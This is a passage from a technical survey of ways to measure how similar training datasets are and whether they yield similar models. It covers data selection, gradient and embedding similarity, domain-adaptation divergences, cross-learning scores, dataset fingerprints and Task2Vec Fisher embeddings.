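*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) comes close to the experiment that Yauney and colleagues proposed. Its method, BETR, embeds training questions from ten benchmarks and a sample of ten million web documents. It ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. A fast classifier then learns to recognise the top 10% and scores the rest of the collection. BETR normally keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

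The experiments covered more than 500 models. Pretraining on the selected text gave the same accuracy on the ten benchmarks as a strong existing filter with about half the computation, and improved results on nine of the ten. It also somewhat reduced the models' broader abilities. When the researchers matched the data to 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained with existing filters.

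So making the training data more similar to a task can raise accuracy on that task. This is compatible with the BIG-bench results, because Yauney and colleagues compared different tasks using the same training data, and differences in difficulty could easily have hidden the effect of similarity. BETR avoids this problem by changing the training data while keeping the tasks fixed.

How closely the data should match the tasks also depends on the model. With a training budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best, but at 10²³, keeping the top 30% did. So a dataset that is better than another for a small model may be worse for a large one.

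In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) tested which embeddings are best for selecting data. They clustered texts from the Pile by embedding and checked whether texts in the same cluster had similar losses partway through training a model with 1.7 billion weights. Embeddings from a much smaller version of the same model were better at grouping texts with similar losses than general-purpose embeddings were. Gecko, a newer embedding model designed for search, did no better than older embedding models.

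They also used the embeddings to remove redundant text by keeping one example from each of about 170 million small clusters. Across 23 tasks and three training runs, the average score was 51.9 with random selection and between 52.9 and 53.8 with the five embeddings. Gecko came second, but more than half of its gain came from a single task, Lambada. The improvements are small, so it's hard to tell which embedding is best.

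Similar losses are also weak evidence that two texts have similar effects on a model. A model can have the same loss on a recipe and a football report but learn different things from them.

### Do similar texts change a model in similar ways?

Gradients give a more direct comparison. If a training step of size η uses the first of two texts, the loss on the second changes by approximately

−η g₁ · g₂,

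where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two texts. When the gradients point in similar directions, training on one text also improves predictions of the other. When they point in opposite directions, it makes those predictions worse.

*GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings with gradients for 500 pairs of sentences that varied in how similar their meanings were. The experiment used Llama 2 7B and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The similarity of two sentences' embeddings was a poor predictor of the similarity of their gradients.

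Embeddings were still somewhat useful. Sridharan and colleagues divided a mixture of finance, fiction, programming and mathematics examples into groups, trained separate LoRA weights on each group, and chose one set of weights for each test question. Accuracy was 38.3% with random groups, 53.3% with groups based on embeddings, and 59.1% with groups based on gradients. Training one set of LoRA weights on all the examples gave 48.1%.

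In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) asked whether the documents most similar to a model's answer also affect it most. For each of 100 prompts, they ranked 100,000 training documents with BM25, a search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. They also ranked the same documents with an influence function, which estimates how removing a document from the training data would change an output.

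For OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the 100 most similar documents and the 100 most influential had 11% in common. That is far more than the 0.1% expected by chance, but still small, so a document can evidently affect an answer without sharing many of its words. Of the 100 most similar documents, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential were among the 1,000 most similar.

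The agreement varied from almost complete for some prompts to none for others. It also depended on how Anders and colleagues estimated influence. With an estimate that used only gradients and took less compute, the overlap in the top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. They didn't test embeddings, which might agree with influence better than BM25 does.

The size and training of the model matter too. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 web documents while mostly preserving their meaning, by translating them into Chinese, French or German, changing some characters, deleting some words, or capitalising every other letter. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its altered version were consistently more alike than those of two unrelated English documents, but in weaker models they often weren't. Distinguishing altered versions from unrelated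 documents is easier than ranking pairs of short sentences by similarity, so this finding doesn't contradict the result from Sridharan and colleagues.

Kazdan and colleagues also derived a formula for how much variety a dataset effectively contains. If it has n documents spread evenly over K meanings, the effective number of independent documents is about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where ρ is the typical similarity between the gradients of different documents with the same meaning. For 10,000 documents with 1,000 meanings, this gives 10,000 when ρ is 0, about 1,670 when ρ is 0.5, and about 910 when ρ is 1. As models improve and ρ rises, the same dataset provides less variety.

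They couldn't afford to train models large enough to test this with translations, so they used exact repeats instead. They trained models of 34 to 344 million weights on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. The repeats did little harm to the smallest models, but raised the loss more as the models got larger. If translations act the same way, an English dataset and its German translation could be almost unrelated for a small model but largely redundant for a large one. Even then, models trained separately on the two would probably answer in different languages.

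## Distances relative to a class of possible predictors

Comparing texts by their words or embeddings can pick up differences that don't affect the trained model. Another approach measures distance relative to a hypothesis class, the set of predictors that a learning algorithm can produce. A difference between two datasets counts only if it changes the output of some predictor in the class. For example, if no predictor's output depends on colour, a set of colour photographs and the same photographs in black and white count as identical.

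Computer scientists developed this idea for domain adaptation, where one trains a predictor on a source with plenty of labelled data and then uses it on a target with few or no labels. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on current users' email that then has to work for a new user.

### Telling the inputs apart with a classifier

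Suppose each predictor h in the class H answers 0 or 1. The divergence between two distributions of inputs, D and D′, is

d_H(D, D′) = 2 × the maximum, over all h in H, of |P_D(h(x) = 1) − P_D′(h(x) = 1)|.

The distance is 0 if every predictor in the class outputs 1 equally often on both datasets, and 2 if some predictor always outputs 1 on one dataset and never on the other.

For example, one dataset might contain the inputs {1, 3, 5, 7} and another {2, 4, 6, 8}. If H contains every possible predictor, one of them separates odd numbers from even ones, so the divergence is 2. If H contains only thresholds, which give one answer above some number and the other below it, the fraction of inputs given a particular answer never differs by more than 1/4 between the datasets, so the divergence is only 0.5.

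One can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to predict which dataset each input came from. If the datasets are equally large and H contains the opposite of every predictor in it, the divergence between the samples is 4a − 2, where a is the accuracy of the best classifier in H. In the example, the best threshold gets five of the eight numbers right, so the divergence is again 4 × 0.625 − 2 = 0.5. Finding the best classifier is intractable for most classes, so in practice one trains a reasonably good one, which can underestimate the divergence.

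The samples also have to be large enough for the class. Ben-David and colleagues give a margin of error that depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 2, so with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the true divergence exceeds the measured one by at most about 0.19, with 95% probability. With the same number of inputs and a VC dimension of 1,000, the margin is about 4, which is useless because the divergence can't exceed 2.

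### A limit on target error

The main theorem limits how badly a predictor can do on the target:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

Here d_HΔH is twice the largest difference between source and target in how often two predictors from H disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single predictor in H can achieve. With finite samples, the bound also needs a margin like the one above.

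To prove the theorem, let h be the trained predictor and g the one that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target input, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of g plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½ d_HΔH higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

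The divergence doesn't use the labels, so conflicting labels affect only λ. The datasets with inputs 0, 2, 10 and 12 from the discussion of OTDD are an example. The swapped dataset exchanges A's two labels, and the regrouped dataset changes the labels of 2 and 12. We assume that H contains a perfect classifier for A.

| Dataset compared with A | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Error of A's classifier on it |
|---|---|---|---|
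| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Regrouped | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

The bound is exactly right in both cases, but only because of λ. Measuring λ requires target labels, which are usually unavailable in domain adaptation. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, and say that otherwise we can't hope to find a good target predictor by training only on the source. If both datasets have labels, one can estimate λ by training a single predictor on both. But a low λ only means that some predictor suits both datasets, and training on either one alone may not find it.

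The theorem is about error, but low error also limits disagreement. For example, two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly can disagree on at most 40.

### Other losses, and a limit on predictions

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to other loss functions, including those for predicting numbers. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(P, Q) = the maximum, over all h and h′ in H, of |average of L(h(x), h′(x)) over P − the same average over Q|.

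If L is 1 when two answers differ and 0 otherwise, this equals ½ d_HΔH.

For lines through the origin with slopes between −2 and 2, and squared loss, the discrepancy is 16 times the difference in the average of x². It is 1,560 between {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and {(10, 20)}, although both give the same least-squares slope. It is zero between {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and {(1, 2), (2, −4)}, which have the same inputs but give slopes of 2 and −1.2. The discrepancy can also be zero when the inputs differ. The inputs {1, 7} and {5} both have an average x² of 25, so the average squared difference between any two lines through the origin is the same on both sets.

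The discrepancy also gives a new bound on target error. Neither this bound nor the earlier one is always tighter, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the new one can be tighter in some plausible cases.

A different theorem in the same paper is more useful here, because it compares two trained models directly. It applies to kernel methods such as support vector machines and kernel ridge regression, which minimise the average loss plus a penalty r‖h‖² on complicated predictors. Suppose the labels in both datasets follow one rule, and H contains that rule. Mansour and colleagues show in their proof that the predictions of the two models differ, at any input, by at most

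κ √(disc / r),

where κ is a constant that depends on the kernel. This limits the behaviour distance on every possible test set, without training either model.

If the labelling rules differ, the limit also depends on δ, the root-mean-square difference between them. For squared loss and a discrepancy of zero, the limit is κ²δ/r. With a penalty of r = 1, the datasets {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and {(1, 2), (2, −4)} give slopes of about 1.43 and −0.86, so the predictions at x = 2 differ by about 4.6. The limit for inputs between −2 and 2 is about 22.6, which is loose, and it gets looser as the penalty shrinks. It doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex and two networks can differ because of the random seed even when the discrepancy and δ are both zero.

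Mansour and colleagues also reweighted the source examples to minimize their discrepancy from the target, which tightens the theorem's limit on how much the two models can differ. For thresholds on a line, each source input gets a weight equal to the share of target inputs between it and the next source input. Reweighting can't help much if many target inputs lie in a region with no source inputs.

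### Predictors that fit both datasets

One can also find all the predictors that fit each dataset and measure how much the two sets of predictors overlap. Unlike the divergence, this measure uses the labels.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every predictor outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Dataset 1 has the label 0 at 0.2 and the label 1 at 0.6, so it allows thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6. Dataset 2 has the label 0 at 0.4 and the label 1 at 0.9, so it allows thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. Thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 fit both datasets. This overlap has length 0.2, which is about 29% of the union's length of 0.7.

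The table shows which thresholds different learners would pick.

| The learner picks | Threshold from dataset 1 | Threshold from dataset 2 | Inputs on which the models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The midpoint | 0.4 | 0.65 | 25% |
| The lowest allowed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| The highest allowed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 30% |
| The one closest to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

Some thresholds fit both datasets, so the two models might agree completely, and they can disagree on at most 70% of inputs. If the allowed ranges were 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9, any two models that fit their own data would disagree on at least 20%. But the overlap doesn't determine which predictor training selects, and even for a single learner, greater overlap doesn't always mean less disagreement. The ranges 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 1 overlap by 40%, compared with 29% for the original pair, but a learner that picks the midpoint of each range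 would choose thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, so its models would disagree on 30% of inputs rather than 25%.

Real datasets often have no predictor that fits every example, so it is more practical to compare the predictors that fit almost as well as the best one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this collection, known as the Rashomon set, in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Models in the set are typically allowed to be 1–3% less accurate than the best one. They find that the set is stable when the data distribution shifts slightly, since the same models remain nearly optimal. They also propose switching to another model from the set when an attacker finds a weakness in the current one. This works only because models in the set can give different answers, so two datasets could share nearly all of their good models and still produce different models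 when trained on.

Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025), in *Data as a Lever*, compare these sets of good models for datasets that differ in only a few examples, and prove that one set can contain the other. Suppose two datasets differ in one example, and every good model has a higher loss on the first dataset's version of that example. If the same loss threshold defines a good model for both datasets, every model that is good on the first is also good on the second. The theorem also assumes that the best possible models agree about which version is harder.

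They also measure ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two good models disagree. In a dataset for predicting income, changing how missing values were filled in moved their measure of disagreement from 14% to 24%. This again describes how much models could differ, but a training run produces only one of them.

### Testing each model on the other dataset

The simplest way to find out which predictor training selects is to train it. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026), in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, train a model on each dataset and test it on the other. Writing e(A→B) for the error on B of a model trained on A, their cross-learning score is

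½ [e(A→B) − e(B→B)] + ½ [e(B→A) − e(A→A)].

Each model's error on its own kind of data, estimated by cross-validation, is subtracted so that a dataset doesn't seem distant just because it is hard. If a classifier learns all four labels in each of our small datasets, the score is 1 between A and the swapped dataset and 0.5 between A and the regrouped one. This correctly places the swapped dataset farther from A, whereas OTDD gave distances of 0 and 42, respectively.

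Sun and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers with noise-free labels and inputs spread equally in all directions, the score equals the angle between the two decision boundaries divided by 180 degrees. In this case, the score also equals the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

When labels are noisy, the score can understate how much two models disagree. Suppose 60% of the examples at some input have the label 1 and 40% have the label 0. A model that answers 0 there is wrong only 20 percentage points more often than one that answers 1, even though the two always disagree. With a 50–50 split, the score would be zero. This could be a serious problem for language models, since a prompt often has many reasonable answers. The score also uses only inputs like those in the two datasets, so it can miss differences on other inputs.

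In simulations with 200 examples per dataset, Sun and colleagues varied how similar the two labelling rules were. Averaged over 50 runs, the score ranked the levels of similarity perfectly in all seven settings. OTDD had rank correlations below 0.16 in three settings and at least 0.99 in two, and didn't apply to the two regression problems. The score is computed from the errors of trained models, so it isn't surprising that it detects changes in the rule they learn, but the comparison shows how badly OTDD can miss those changes.

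The evidence on transfer is weaker. For predicting deaths among intensive-care patients, the score put six of ten source hospitals in a "positive transfer" zone and four in an ambiguous one. Adding a hospital's data to the training set reduced the average error for all six, but also for three of the four ambiguous hospitals. An earlier measure, from *A partition-based similarity for classification distributions* (2020), compares the regions into which good classifiers divide the inputs. For one task based on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, its ranking of source datasets correlated with accuracy after transfer.

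Sun and colleagues found that the original score underestimates transfer for deep networks, because fine-tuning can correct a network's internal representation of the inputs. They therefore train the main part of the network on both datasets together, freeze it, and train only a separate final part on each dataset. This makes sense for predicting transfer, but the original version is better for predicting behaviour, because sharing most of the network removes differences that separate training would have produced.

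### Recognising a dataset in a model's output

A language model predicts the next word instead of a label, and that word is part of the text. A classifier that reads whole texts can therefore detect conflicts that the divergence misses in labelled data. For instance, it could easily tell apart two datasets with the same questions but opposite answers.

Torralba and Efros introduced the test of training a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from in 2011. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) revived the test for large modern image collections, with a control in which the "datasets" were random samples of a single dataset. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024; a different Mansour) applied it to text, using large collections of web pages that language-model developers had filtered in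 similar ways.

A classifier with 160 million weights identified whether a text came from C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When it had to choose only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right 87% of the time, which gives a divergence of about 1.5 out of 2 by the formula 4a − 2. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task. Much of the difference is superficial. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered the accuracy to 72%, and a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63%.

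Mansour and Heckel then tested whether models reproduce these differences. They took three public models, trained on RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu respectively, and had each generate 8,192 texts from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% of real texts. The models also differed in size and developer, but the classifier had never seen their output, so it must have been recognising features of the datasets. Gobeajă (2026) reports in *idSCD* that datasets also leave recognisable traces inside a model, in the incidental correlations it learns.

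The datasets that are easiest to tell apart don't always produce the most different models. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model on each dataset and measured its perplexity on the others. On FineWeb, the model trained on C4 had 14% higher perplexity than the model trained on FineWeb itself, and in the other direction the difference was 12%. For FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, the differences were 22% and 31%, even though the classifier distinguished them only 78% of the time. This is probably because FineWeb-Edu consists of the educational texts in FineWeb. A classifier can't determine whether such a text came from the filtered collection or the full one, but a model trained on FineWeb-Edu gets no training on FineWeb's other texts.

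A classifier's accuracy at telling two datasets apart depends on how many texts differ, not on how much those texts affect the model. If someone replaces 1% of a dataset, even a classifier that recognises every replacement can reach only 50.5% accuracy.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested the connection between recognisable datasets and different models more thoroughly. They used seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Given only the people's messages, a simple classifier on top of a language model's embeddings named the right collection 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Matching three pairs of collections by topic, kind of request and conversation length lowered the accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points, so the usual ways of describing such data miss most of what distinguishes it.

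They then fine-tuned a model on each collection to play the user's part, and measured how much worse each model predicted the users in the other collections. Their measure has the same form as the cross-learning score, with log-perplexity in place of error. Across the 21 pairs, its correlation with the classifier's accuracy was 0.80 for Llama-based models and 0.86 for Qwen-based models. Six of the pairs include HH-RLHF, an unusual collection in which paid workers wrote the messages. Those pairs were the easiest to tell apart and had some of the largest gaps, which may account for part of the correlation.

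In their most relevant test, Suh and Chang took ten pairs of user models, gave both models in each pair the same goals from a third collection, and had them talk to the same chatbot. New classifiers trained on these conversations could tell the two models apart 63% to 92% of the time. Ranking the pairs by this accuracy gives almost the same order as for the original datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.96 based on the published accuracies. A classifier can probably distinguish, to some extent, even two models that differ only in their seeds, and Suh and Chang don't report that baseline. But classifiers trained only on the real conversations also identified the right model 59% to 75% of the time, which differences between seeds wouldn't explain.

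The differences also affected how well a chatbot performed. Suh and Chang had the user models give the same 100 mathematics problems to one chatbot, and its success rate ranged from 9.6% to 26.8% depending on which collection the user model was trained on.

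## Task embeddings from a probe network

The cross-learning score requires training a model on every dataset and testing each model on every other dataset. With 1,460 datasets, there would be more than a million pairs. A task embedding takes less computation because it turns each dataset, including its labels, into a single list of numbers, and comparing two lists takes almost no time. *TASK2VEC* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) computes this list with a probe network, an already trained network used to measure every dataset. The probe was ResNet-34, an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

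### Which weights a dataset depends on

The last layer of the probe turns the network's internal features into labels. Task2Vec replaces this layer and trains a new one on the dataset, while the earlier layers keep their weights. It then measures how sensitive the predictions are to each of the earlier weights. For weight w_i, this sensitivity is the Fisher information,

F_i = the average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w_i)²,

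where x runs over the inputs in the dataset and y is a random label, chosen with the probabilities that the network itself gives for x. Changing w_i by a small amount δ shifts the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½F_iδ². If a task doesn't depend on a weight, its Fisher information is close to zero.

The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store. Achille and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which holds the F_i, and average it over the weights in each filter. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. This gives one number per filter, regardless of how many classes the dataset has.

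They also work out the formula for a small network with one hidden layer and two possible labels. The Fisher information of the weight from input j to hidden unit k is the average of

p(1 − p) · v_k² · z_k²(1 − z_k)² · x_j²,

where p is the probability of one of the labels, z_k is the output of the hidden unit, and v_k is the weight that the last layer gives to it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Inputs near the decision boundary therefore count for much more than easy ones, and harder tasks tend to have larger embeddings. The factor v_k² is zero for any unit that the task doesn't use, so two tasks with the same pictures but different labels can have different embeddings.

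However, exchanging the two labels turns v_k into −v_k and p into 1 − p, which leaves the formula unchanged. Task2Vec therefore can't tell our small dataset A from its swapped version, and neither can OTDD. Achille and colleagues list this invariance among the method's useful properties, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict transfer.

### Comparing two embeddings

The entries for different filters can have very different scales, so an ordinary cosine distance might depend mostly on a few large ones. Task2Vec first divides each embedding by the sum of the two, entry by entry:

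d(A, B) = 1 − cos(F_A / (F_A + F_B), F_B / (F_A + F_B)).

Suppose a probe has only two weights, and the embeddings are (4, 1) for a target dataset and (2, 1) for a source. Adding the embeddings entry by entry gives 6 and 2. Dividing each embedding by these sums gives (0.67, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.5), and the cosine distance between them is 0.057. Multiplying the first entry of both embeddings by 100 would not change this distance.

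The distance is the same in both directions, but transfer is not. Training first on a broad, difficult dataset often helps more than training on a similar but simple one. Achille and colleagues therefore use a second score for choosing a source,

score(A → B) = d(A, B) − α · d(A, 0),

where 0 stands for the trivial embedding, which a dataset gets when there is nothing to learn from it. Lower scores are better, and α = 0.15 worked best in their experiments. The table uses (1, 1) as the trivial embedding and (4, 1) as the target.

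| Source embedding | Distance from target | Distance from trivial embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.048 |
| (9, 1) | 0.076 | 0.352 | 0.024 |

The first source is closer to the target, but the second has the better score. This correction measures difficulty imperfectly because the distance ignores the overall size of an embedding. For example, (9, 9) has distance zero from (1, 1). The correction favours tasks that depend on some weights much more than others.

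### Tests on animals, plants and clothes

Achille and colleagues computed embeddings for 1,460 image classification tasks. Of these, 232 involved distinguishing species within a group, such as rodents or an order of birds, and 1,228 involved classifying clothes by attributes such as colour or material.

The paper compares the distances between species tasks with the biological taxonomy. Grouping the tasks by distance reproduced the main taxonomic groups, and a task's nearest neighbours tended to be those covering the most closely related species. The paper shows this agreement in plots but doesn't give a correlation coefficient. Bird tasks from two separate image collections were also close together.

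The clothing tasks are a better test of whether Task2Vec uses the labels, since they all use the same kind of pictures. An embedding based only on the pictures put them all in one cluster. Task2Vec separated them and placed the tasks of recognising jeans, denim and ripped clothes near one another.

The main practical test was to choose a feature extractor, a trained network whose features a new classifier can use. Most candidates were copies of the ImageNet network that the researchers had fine-tuned on one task or a group of related tasks. For each new task, they trained a simple classifier on top of each candidate and recorded its test error. The table shows the relative increase in error over the best candidate for each task. The best candidates had average errors of 31.2% on the species tasks and 22.9% on a mixture of species and clothing tasks.

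| How the extractor is chosen | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +60% | +112% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | +30% | +76% |
| Smallest symmetric distance | +43% | +40% |
| Best asymmetric score | +10% | +29% |
| Asymmetric score with a learned correction for each extractor | +7% | +28% |

Always using the ImageNet network is roughly equivalent to choosing the largest dataset. On the species tasks, this worked better than choosing the most similar task, probably because many similar tasks were too simple to teach useful features. The asymmetric score, which combines similarity with a correction for difficulty, did much better than either. This is good evidence that Task2Vec can predict transferability, though the result depends on the correction as well as on similarity.

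### Choosing an intermediate task for a language model

In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text. They fine-tuned BERT on a source task, then on a target task, and measured how much training on the source improved performance on the target. Their 33 datasets covered classification and regression, question answering, and sequence labelling (labelling each word, for example with its part of speech).

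Vu and colleagues compared two embeddings. One averages BERT's embeddings of the texts and ignores the labels. The other uses Fisher information, which they computed after fine-tuning all of BERT on each dataset, so the probe was no longer fixed. For each target, they ranked the 32 possible sources by similarity and recorded the rank of the source that helped most. The table gives the average rank when the target had 1,000 training examples. Random ranking would give an average of 16.5.

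| Target tasks | Largest source first | Text embedding | Fisher embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Sequence labelling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

Both embeddings beat dataset size here, but the Fisher embedding was clearly better than the text embedding only for sequence labelling. Many of those datasets put different labels on text from the same collection, so their texts alone can't distinguish them. With the full target datasets, size beat the text embedding for classification, at 8.5 against 13.1, but the Fisher embedding did better than both, at 6.2. Size also did well when the candidates were limited to tasks of the same kind. For question-answering targets with 1,000 examples, the best source among the other question-answering datasets had an average position of 2.3 out of 10 when ranked by size and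 2.5 when ranked by the Fisher embedding.

Neither embedding explained some of the larger effects. For example, learning to label parts of speech greatly improved performance on DROP, a set of reading questions, when few DROP examples were available.

Later comparisons also gave mixed results. *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) reports regret, the percentage of performance lost by using the chosen source instead of the best one. With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, choosing the source at random gave an average regret of 6.8%. Choosing the largest dataset gave 6.7%, briefly fine-tuning on a few examples gave 1.7%, and using sentence embeddings gave 1.2%. So a simple text embedding can work very well, at least for that collection of tasks.

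In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 130 pairs of tasks with a frozen T5 model. For each task they trained a soft prompt, a list of 100 vectors placed before the input, and used the average vector as the task's embedding. Selecting tasks by this embedding gave an average regret of 2.0%, compared with 2.3% for the better of two text embeddings and 2.8% for choosing the largest dataset. However, choosing the largest dataset gave lower regret for question answering (0.9% against 1.0%) and multiple-choice tasks (1.4% against 1.7%).

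The choice of source also had little effect on the average score, which was 77.2 with no intermediate task, 77.7 with the largest source, and 78.1 with the source chosen by the prompt embedding. For COPA, a reasoning task with 400 training examples, the best source was a different dataset under each of three random seeds, so no embedding could predict it reliably.

### A cheaper estimate of the Fisher information

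Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, needed about 14 hours to compute Fisher embeddings for 22 of the datasets from Vu and colleagues. They tried instead to use the running average of the squared gradient that Adam, a widely used optimiser, already keeps for each weight during training. Loading these averages takes less than a tenth of a second.

The two quantities are similar but not the same. The Fisher information averages the squared gradients of individual examples, whereas Adam averages the gradients over a batch before squaring. If a batch contains two examples with gradients of 1 and −1, the Fisher calculation gives 1 and Adam's gives 0. Adam's estimate also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different.

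Despite this, the lower-compute version was about as useful as the ordinary Fisher embedding. When the 21 sources were ranked for a classification or regression task, the best source had an average position of 6.7 with the lower-compute version, 9 with the ordinary one, and 11.6 when ranked by dataset size. For question answering, the positions were 5.8, 8 and 10.8. The ordinary version did better on both groups of tasks by mean reciprocal rank, which gives most credit for ranking the best source first. Li and colleagues warn that these rankings are noisy because many sources help about equally, so I wouldn't conclude that either version is better.

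Researchers usually test such distances by using them to choose a source for transfer learning. *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (2020) compares several of them with the effects of fine-tuning because "task distances are often designed to predict this quantity". None of these studies trained separate models on two datasets and checked whether the models gave the same answers.

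### The alignment coefficient

Text without labels can also have a Task2Vec embedding, since predicting the next token is a task. In *Beyond Scale* (2023), Miranda, Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 as a fixed probe. For each of many small batches of text, they retrained its last layer and computed the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The average cosine distance between the embeddings of batches from one dataset is that dataset's diversity coefficient.

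Chawla, Sahai and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance*, used the same embeddings to compare training data with test data. Their alignment coefficient is

align(D₁, D₂) = 1 − the average distance between a batch from D₁ and a batch from D₂.

A dataset's alignment with itself is therefore one minus its diversity, not 1. From the diversities Miranda and colleagues report, it would be about 0.76 for C4 and 0.84 for a collection of US patents. A varied training set can thus score lower than a narrow one just because its batches differ more from one another. The energy statistic avoids this by subtracting the distances within each dataset.

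Chawla and colleagues found that models had lower loss and perplexity on test data when their training data was better aligned with it. This held both for pretraining and for fine-tuning on autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into code that a computer can check. The linear fit was very close. For proofs, the paper gives r², the share of variation the fit accounts for, as 0.96 in one place and 0.987 in another. But each fine-tuning dataset had only about 4,000 tokens, or a few pages of text, so the models may have learned the format of the examples more than how to translate mathematics.

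Yauney and colleagues found no reliable link between text similarity and accuracy. Unlike them, Chawla and colleagues varied the training data, as in the BETR experiments. They also predicted loss, which can improve without any change in accuracy.

The diversity of the training data may also affect a model's loss. Miranda and colleagues trained models on patents, on medical abstracts, and on a mixture of the two. These datasets had diversities of 0.158, 0.168 and 0.195, respectively. Loss on general web text fell as diversity rose, with an average r² of about 0.8. However, each r² came from a line fitted to only three datasets, and the mixture may have lowered the loss simply because it covered more subjects.

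### How much of the distance comes from the probe

Embeddings from a fixed probe are comparable because the same position in each one refers to the same filter. But the distances between them depend on what the probe learned earlier. If the probe has no feature that separates two kinds of mushroom, the embedding can't show that a dataset depends on such a feature, even though another network might learn it easily.

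Achille and colleagues tested three image networks as probes on the species tasks. Choosing extractors with a ResNet probe gave errors 10% above the best possible, compared with 11% for DenseNet. The older VGG network gave 38%, which is worse than always using the ImageNet extractor. On the ten tasks with the most data, the gap between VGG and the others shrank to about 5 percentage points, so noise from small datasets probably caused part of the gap.

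They also tried two very different probes on 64 artificial tasks, each of which divided a square into two categories. One probe used polynomials and the other used random features, yet both put similar-looking tasks close together. This suggests that the geometry doesn't come entirely from the probe, although they compared the results only by eye.

The probe that worked best for choosing extractors had an advantage, because the extractors were fine-tuned copies of the same ImageNet network. This is a reason to choose a probe that resembles the network one plans to train. No measure can suit every learning algorithm, so some dependence on the probe is desirable, but distances computed with one probe may not hold for a different learner.

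Vu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole probe on each dataset, which brings the embedding closer to what a model would learn. They found that fine-tuning predicted transfer better when data were scarce, even though a fixed probe makes the matrices more comparable in theory. Sileo and Moens (2021), in *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, found that such Fisher embeddings contained little recognisable information about 101 text tasks. A simple classifier identified the type of task from them 36% of the time, compared with 51% from average text embeddings and 21% for always guessing the most common type.

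Sileo and Moens also trained one network on all the tasks together, with a separate learned embedding for each task. They repeated the training and compared each task's ten nearest neighbours between runs, dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number that appeared in either list. This overlap averaged only 10% to 26%, depending on the type of task, and 26% means that about four of the ten neighbours were the same. Random neighbours would overlap by about 5%. The random seed can therefore affect which tasks appear similar, as well as the models.

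Fisher information squares each gradient, which removes its sign, so two datasets that push the same weights in opposite directions can have identical embeddings. A better probe therefore wouldn't solve the problem with swapped labels. Distances based on how the weights change during training preserve the direction.

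## Training on each dataset and comparing the models

The most direct way to test whether two datasets produce the same model is to train a network on each and compare their outputs on the same test inputs. The comparison immediately reveals swapped labels, but it requires training on every dataset, preferably with several seeds.

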